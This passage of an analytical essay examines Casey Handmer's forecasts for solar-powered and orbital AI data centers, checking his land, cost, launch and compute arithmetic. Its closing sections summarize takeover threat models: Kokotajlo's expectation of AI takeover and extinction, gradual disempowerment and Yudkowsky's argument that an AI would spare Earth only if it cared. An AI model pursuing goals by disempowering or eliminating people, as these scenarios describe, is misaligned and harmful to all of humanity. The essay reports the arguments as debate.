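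Adding backup generators to a solar site strengthens his opponents' case. Generators that supply only 10% of the energy over a year still have to carry most or all of the load on the worst days, so the developer must buy nearly a full set. With those and a gas supply, it can run the generators all year, and the solar panels only save fuel, a cost that hyperscalers are supposed not to care about. Avoiding the queue for generators may be the best argument for Handmer's more expensive, purely solar version.

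He agreed with Patel that getting land and permits is "kind of a nightmare". The hard part is assembling the land, though he said it needn't be in one piece or flat. He said 50,000 acres in Texas would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or about 0.1% of the $250 billion that Patel guessed for the chips. Four times as much land would still cost less than 1%.

Handmer blames permitting delays on NEPA, the federal law that requires environmental reviews, which he says can take four years. He wants Congress to exempt solar, or to let developers put money in escrow to pay for removing the panels after 20 years. His complaint is reasonable for federal land, where he suggested Nevada as a possible site. The Trump administration has also put up new barriers to solar on federal land, according to E&E News. But NEPA applies only when a project needs federal approval, money or land, so a private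 site in Texas can often avoid it. A NEPA exemption also wouldn't stop local governments from rejecting projects. Counties in Virginia rejected more megawatts of solar than they approved in 2024, according to Utility Dive.

Gas projects also face permit problems. New Mexico's top land official blocked a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data center of about 2.5 GW for Oracle and OpenAI. Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a gas plant in New Jersey. If enough of these projects stall, solar will be more attractive to developers. Some may go back to the grid instead, and Colossus 1 has already connected to it.

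### The 2027 forecast

In August 2025 Handmer said that "by 2027, the majority of new data centers going in" would be mostly solar. He clarified that he meant projects breaking ground then. His prediction has another year to come true, but the evidence so far is heavily against it.

Most planned US data centers will use the grid. Developers of those with their own power have mostly chosen gas, although his prediction should come true there first. In February, Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026) reported Cleanview's finding that gas made up nearly 75% of planned on-site power equipment and almost all of what developers would install in 2026 and 2027. In March, BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold,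 BNEF Says* (2026).

Much of this will never get built. In June, only about 2 GW of on-site power was running, and 60% of the announced total existed only as announcements or early plans. But gas construction has sped up since. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled.

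Google's Meitner Energy Center in Texas is the closest large-scale project to Handmer's vision. Intersect, the energy developer that Google's parent company agreed to buy in December 2025, says the site will have more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and batteries next to the data center, with on-site gas meeting a minority of demand. The project doesn't quite fit his forecast because wind will supply part of the power. The companies haven't disclosed the size of the data center, according to Latitude Media's *Google and Intersect to build first post-acquisition project in Texas*.

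Off-grid projects are either much smaller or not clearly solar. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes a system for small data centers that Crusoe has tested with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar firm Erthos. pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026) covers a solar project for cryptocurrency mining in Tonopah, Nevada. ESS News' *Energy Vault to supply 1.25 GW of off-grid BESS* (2026) reports a battery order for a 1.25 GW power system at a hyperscaler's off-grid site in Texas, but does not identify what will charge the batteries.

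Handmer's forecast looks better if power bought through the grid counts. In its July outlook, S&P forecasts that the US will add more than 90 GW of generating and storage capacity in 2026, most of it solar and batteries, while gas capacity will grow by only 1.7 GW after retirements. Hyperscalers signed contracts for more than 40 GW of solar in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026). In *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026), BloombergNEF expects record additions of clean power, partly because of data centers.

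However, these contracts don't make a data center run on solar. Google will buy all the power from Steel River's first two phases, but according to Canary Media's *Google buys power from record-busting solar-battery site in Arkansas*, that power will flow into the local utility's grid, and at night Google's data center will use whatever the grid supplies. Nutall (2026) reports in *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas* that Meta has also bought solar power in Texas, from a project less than half the size of the gas plant planned for its El Paso data center. S&P Global (2026) found in September that proposed gas capacity in the queues to connect to the grid had surged, while the share of renewables and batteries had fallen for a second year.

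Handmer's forecast, as he originally meant it, will almost certainly be wrong. A solar site that breaks ground in 2027 needs tens of thousands of acres per gigawatt, so its developer should be assembling that land now. Patel said in 2025 that companies breaking ground in 2027 were probably already planning their sites. "That's why they're calling me," Handmer replied. He said the callers were all talking about 5 GW in the next few years, and he expected those projects to be more than 90% solar.

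## Where does he think this growth leads, and does he see danger in it?

At the end of *How to Feed the AIs*, his 2024 essay on solar-powered data centers, Handmer asked whether they would cover the whole Earth in panels. He began with the price of land. A one-gigawatt site costs about $60 billion and takes up 20,000 acres, or $3 million an acre. A developer who spends 3% of that budget on land can therefore offer around $100,000 an acre, while the average price of US cropland is about $6,000. Because AI developers can outbid farmers so easily, he wrote, AI will create an "irresistibly strong economic forcing function" to put panels everywhere, including on the oceans. He thought this would take about 20 years at the rates of the time.

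A developer who can afford $100,000 an acre will still buy desert first. At Handmer's density, Nevada's roughly 71 million acres would hold 3.5 TW of data centers, about the world's average electricity use today. He told Patel that he would never sacrifice Nevada to AI, then added that people would go there to see the solar. Farmland comes under pressure only once demand has grown far beyond 3.5 TW. Handmer found it hard to imagine the chip industry making 100 billion H100s, and even those would need only 1.4 billion acres, about 4% of the world's land. He wanted 2 billion acres for synthetic fuel, so that everyone could use as much oil and gas as Americans do.

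The 20-year timeline is also optimistic. Covering the planet would take about 127,000 TW of panels, and the world had about 2 TW when he wrote, so the total would have to grow by 74% a year. The market had grown by 85% in 2023, and he may have had that year in mind. At the 40–50% annual growth he gave in *Radical Energy Abundance*, it would take 27 to 33 years, and at the 17% implied by SolarPower Europe's forecast, about 70 years. Cost is a bigger problem. At $3 million an acre, covering the Earth would cost around 3,000 times the world's current annual output.

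### 150 billion brains

Handmer also worked out how much thinking an Earth fully covered in solar panels could support. He assumed the panels would turn all the sunlight reaching the planet into electricity, which would run H100 chips at 700 watts each. He assumed that each chip does 60 trillion calculations a second and a human brain does 10^17.

173,000 TW ÷ 700 W = 247 trillion H100s

247 trillion × 6 × 10^13 = 1.5 × 10^28 calculations per second

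1.5 × 10^28 ÷ 10^17 = 150 billion brains

A human brain runs on 20 watts. He wrote that if computers ever became that efficient, the same sunlight could support about "5 quadrillion AI souls".

At 20 watts each, the sunlight would support about 8.7 quadrillion. By Handmer's figures, one brain equals about 1,700 H100s, and he seems to have reached 5 quadrillion by rounding that down to 1,000.

The 150 billion follows from his assumptions, but only about half of that sunlight reaches the ground, and good panels convert about a quarter of what they receive. The figure depends far more on how many chips equal one brain. A year later, talking to Patel, he treated a megawatt of H100s as 1,000 people, or about one chip per brain.

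| | 1,700 H100s per brain (2024) | One H100 per brain (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight, perfect panels | 150 billion brains | 247 trillion |
| Sunlight at the surface, 25% efficient panels | 19 billion | 31 trillion |
| The same, on land only | 5 billion | 9 trillion |

Both rates are defensible. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain might take from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second, and that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. In 2024 Handmer used the top of that range and the H100's speed at high-precision arithmetic. At lower precision, which AI models mostly use, the chip does about 10^15 calculations a second, and this gives Patel's match of one chip to one brain.

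At the first rate, panels on every field and city on Earth would run fewer minds than there are people alive now, while at the second they would run about a thousand per person. Handmer doesn't appear to have explained the change in rate, and may not have noticed it.

### From spare land to orbit

In 2024 Handmer doubted that AI would move to space. He guessed that a satellite to carry the chips would cost about $10 per watt and launching it another $30, compared with less than $4 for solar power and batteries on the ground. He wrote that power and water were thousands of times easier to get on Earth. But he allowed that Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, could lower the cost substantially.

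By May 2026 he was much keener on orbital AI. Handmer (2026), in *How to build a lunar mass driver*, compares it to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He had predicted in 2019 that Starlink would be very lucrative, and it earned over $10 billion in 2025. Few things made in space can make money on Earth, because access to space costs so much. Information is an exception, since it comes down by radio. AI produces information too, and he thinks people will pay more per bit for it than for Starlink's data.

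His case depends on launch prices. He estimates that one Starship could deliver 15 MW of solar power to orbit, and that at $500 a kilogram, launch would be only 5% of the cost of a satellite. The chips account for most of the cost but weigh almost nothing compared with the cheap panels and radiators, which make up most of the weight.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a cost study also from May 2026, argues that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether SpaceX can reuse Starship as well as it reuses its smaller Falcon rocket. The table compares the study's thresholds with Handmer's prices, assuming 100 watts per kilogram, or 150 tonnes for 15 MW.

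| Launch price per kg | Launch cost per watt | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | The Space Shuttle, by Handmer's figure |
| $500 | $5 | Handmer's cautious case |
| $250 | $2.50 | Forethought: space power costs the same as off-grid power on the ground today |
| $100 | $1 | Handmer's hope for Starship; Forethought: competitive with an optimistic ground project |
| $50 | $0.50 | Forethought: possible savings |

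So Handmer's cautious price is twice the one at which Forethought expects space to break even. His 5% doesn't affect this comparison, because the chips cost about the same wherever they run. A company that moves to orbit saves mainly on the power plant and cooling. If a ground plant costs less than $4 per watt, as he said in 2024, then launch alone at $500 a kilogram costs more than the whole plant. Space looks much better at current US prices, where his off-grid design costs about $16 per watt. If his forecasts of cheap solar on Earth prove accurate, companies will have less reason to move to orbit.

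He might answer that hyperscalers care more about speed than cost, as he does when he compares solar with gas. Forethought notes that orbital data centers don't currently face the same permitting delays as those on the ground. But deploying them quickly also requires a rocket that flies often.

### A launch every eight minutes

Handmer calculates that SpaceX would need 67,000 launches a year, or one every eight minutes, to put 1 TW into orbit annually. He thinks seven or eight launch pads could manage this if each were ready again within an hour. Each launch would burn the equivalent of 10,000 barrels of oil, so a year's launches would use less than a week of the world's oil supply. These figures are consistent with each other, but later in the post he refers to "hundreds of thousands of Starships per year", which doesn't match them. The 10 million tonnes and trillion dollars of launch revenue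 he mentions alongside it do match 67,000 launches at 150 tonnes and $100 a kilogram.

He compares this to the world's 100,000 commercial flights a day. But there were only about 300 orbital launches worldwide in 2025, and Starship had flown only 11 times by early 2026.

Handmer admits that chip supply is a constraint but sets it aside. At a kilowatt each, 1 TW would take a billion H100s every year, ten times the world total for 2028 based on Patel's figures. At the $50 per watt Handmer gave for data centers in 2024, it would cost $50 trillion a year, around two fifths of world output. He says that China made over 1 TW of solar panels in 2025, but the whole world installed at most 664 GW that year. He probably confused the Chinese factories' capacity with their output.

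Elon Musk expects something close to this scale soon. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) report in *To Boldly Go* that he said in February he expected a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year to be going into space within five years. They expect space to match Earth on cost only in the late 2030s, though they think orbital data centers could start to be viable sooner. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to produce thousands of AI satellites, starting as soon as late 2027.

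### Factories on the Moon

SpaceX also wants to build satellites on the Moon. According to Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026), its regulatory filings describe factories that would extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from lunar soil. The company would ship the chips from Earth and send finished satellites into space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that works because the Moon has low gravity and no air.

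Handmer is less enthusiastic about a lunar launcher than about orbital AI in general. He points out that if launch from Earth is only 5% of a satellite's cost, a lunar launcher can't save much, and it would be expensive to start. He sees a use for it only if demand outgrows the capacity to launch from Earth and pushes launch prices back toward Shuttle levels. Launch would then be more than four fifths of a satellite's cost. The Moon would have to supply more than the 10 million tonnes a year that he thinks Starship could lift.

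Handmer also acknowledges that separating metals from rock takes so much energy that a tonne of basalt, which contains about $1,300 worth of metal, sells for $20 as gravel. Terraform is working on this problem. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has used imitation lunar soil to demonstrate a process for making working solar panels, though Handmer says it isn't clear whether such panels would generate as much energy as it takes to make them.

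### One square meter of silicon

In the far future Handmer described to Patel, people no longer have bodies. He imagines a sheet of silicon one meter square and as thin as paper, floating in space, with a solar cell around the edge and a chip in the middle that runs one human mind. The person would steer by the pressure of sunlight and talk to friends by laser. Handmer called this "the future human form" and his own "final form."

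He said this assumed "a little bit of software improvement". A square meter of good solar cells near the Earth produces about 340 watts, half of what an H100 needs, so he is right if each brain takes one chip. At his 2024 rate of 1,000 chips per brain, the sheet would have to cover 2,000 square meters.

Handmer also thought that turning the Earth's crust into thinking silicon would be "pretty quick". A panel needs only about 20 micrometers of silicon, he said, which comes to 47 grams per square meter. Refining that much takes less than 5 kilowatt-hours by current methods, which a square meter of panel in a sunny place produces in about three days. Building the refinery takes about 18 months, though he expects very cheap power to allow cruder and faster methods. An industry that could copy itself every 18 months would grow by 59% a year, about twice the threshold for explosive growth.

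Handmer was plainly joking when he ended a recruiting pitch by saying that Terraform's staff would eventually go to Mars and "help our robot overlords make more of themselves out of dirt". It is harder to tell whether he was serious about the silicon body. He worked out its area, its thickness and how it would steer, and he sounded pleased at the prospect. He also suggested that after four billion years of growing more complicated, life might be collapsing toward the simplest way of turning sunlight into thought, but said he had no strong reason to believe it.

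### The dangers he mentions

Most of the dangers Handmer talks about come from building too little. He told Patel that if industry doesn't give up fossil fuels within 10 or 20 years, countries will become poorer, as he thinks Britain did when its coal ran out, and the sea will flood coastal cities. He also wants to inject sulfur into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. McKenzie lists "the moral case for increasing energy consumption" among the subjects of their 2024 conversation. Environmental law makes Handmer angry because it slows down solar.

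He worries about household electricity bills. Prices had just jumped in an auction run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, and he called them "unsustainably high" for people who need to heat and cool their homes. He proposes that data centers build their own power plants and share the surplus. His one-megawatt design has enough extra panels to produce two and a half times what the chips use, and he suggested that a nearby town could take the rest at almost no cost. That would help on sunny days, but in a dark week the data center would need all its power and the town would need another supply.

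He came closest to a warning about AI itself in 2024, when he asked whether AI is "a solar panel maximizer, rather than a paperclip maximizer". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip maximizer to show how an AI with a harmless goal could destroy everything people value by turning all matter into paperclips. In Handmer's version, ordinary buyers and sellers cover the planet with solar panels because computing pays better than wheat, without anyone programming a bad goal. "We should probably think about how we want this to play out," he wrote, and the essay ended there, apart from the forecast of 20 years.

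Handmer does not appear to have published a view on human extinction from AI, on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) or on whether governments should pause or regulate AI development. None of these topics comes up in the essay or the Patel interview. He told Patel that there was an industrial side to all this "and then there's a cultural point as well", but Patel asked to start with the industrial side, and Handmer never explained the cultural point.

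### The case that fast industrial growth is dangerous

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, expects a similar industrial boom to lead by default to AI takeover and human extinction, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view. He imagines superintelligent AI directing robots in factories and on building sites, perhaps after first coaching unskilled workers through their phones. Whoever builds such an economy first would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so nobody wants to go slowly. The AI could wipe people out because it could pursue its goals better without them, even if it didn't hate them. Kokotajlo puts the odds of a better future at roughly 25–30%.

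Handmer's own comparison of AI with the engines that replaced horses fits this argument uncomfortably well. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million by 1960. Unlike the horses, people have a say in what happens to them, at least for now. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose that influence without any AI rebelling. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would have less reason to if machines filled all of these roles.

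The size of the solar system removes one motive for AI to harm people, but it doesn't protect them if they are in the way. If AI runs on sheets of silicon in orbit, it has little use for farmland, so the paved Earth that Handmer pictured before he became enthusiastic about space is less likely. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI economy could spare it and give up almost no energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, responded to this argument in 2024. He wrote that billionaires don't hand strangers $77 just because it is a tiny fraction of their wealth, and that an AI would leave the Earth its sunlight only if it cared about the people there.

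Another danger comes from whoever controls the machines. Cheap orbital computing would depend heavily on SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and it isn't clear which country's rules would apply to a data center in orbit. Handmer sees the reach of Musk's companies as a strength, since they can go "all the way through down into primary material supply if they need to". But he thinks synthetic fuel "levels the playing field", because a sunny country without oil could make its own. That would spread energy more widely, but it wouldn't help a country that can't get chips or rockets.

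He does not appear to have answered any of these arguments, though they nearly came up in the interview. The chip forecast he accepted when Patel read it out came from *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one of them, AI kills almost everyone, fills the Earth's surface with data centers and laboratories, and launches rings of satellites around the Sun. Patel had said a listener could accept the numbers without "their singularity thing", and Handmer responded only to the numbers.
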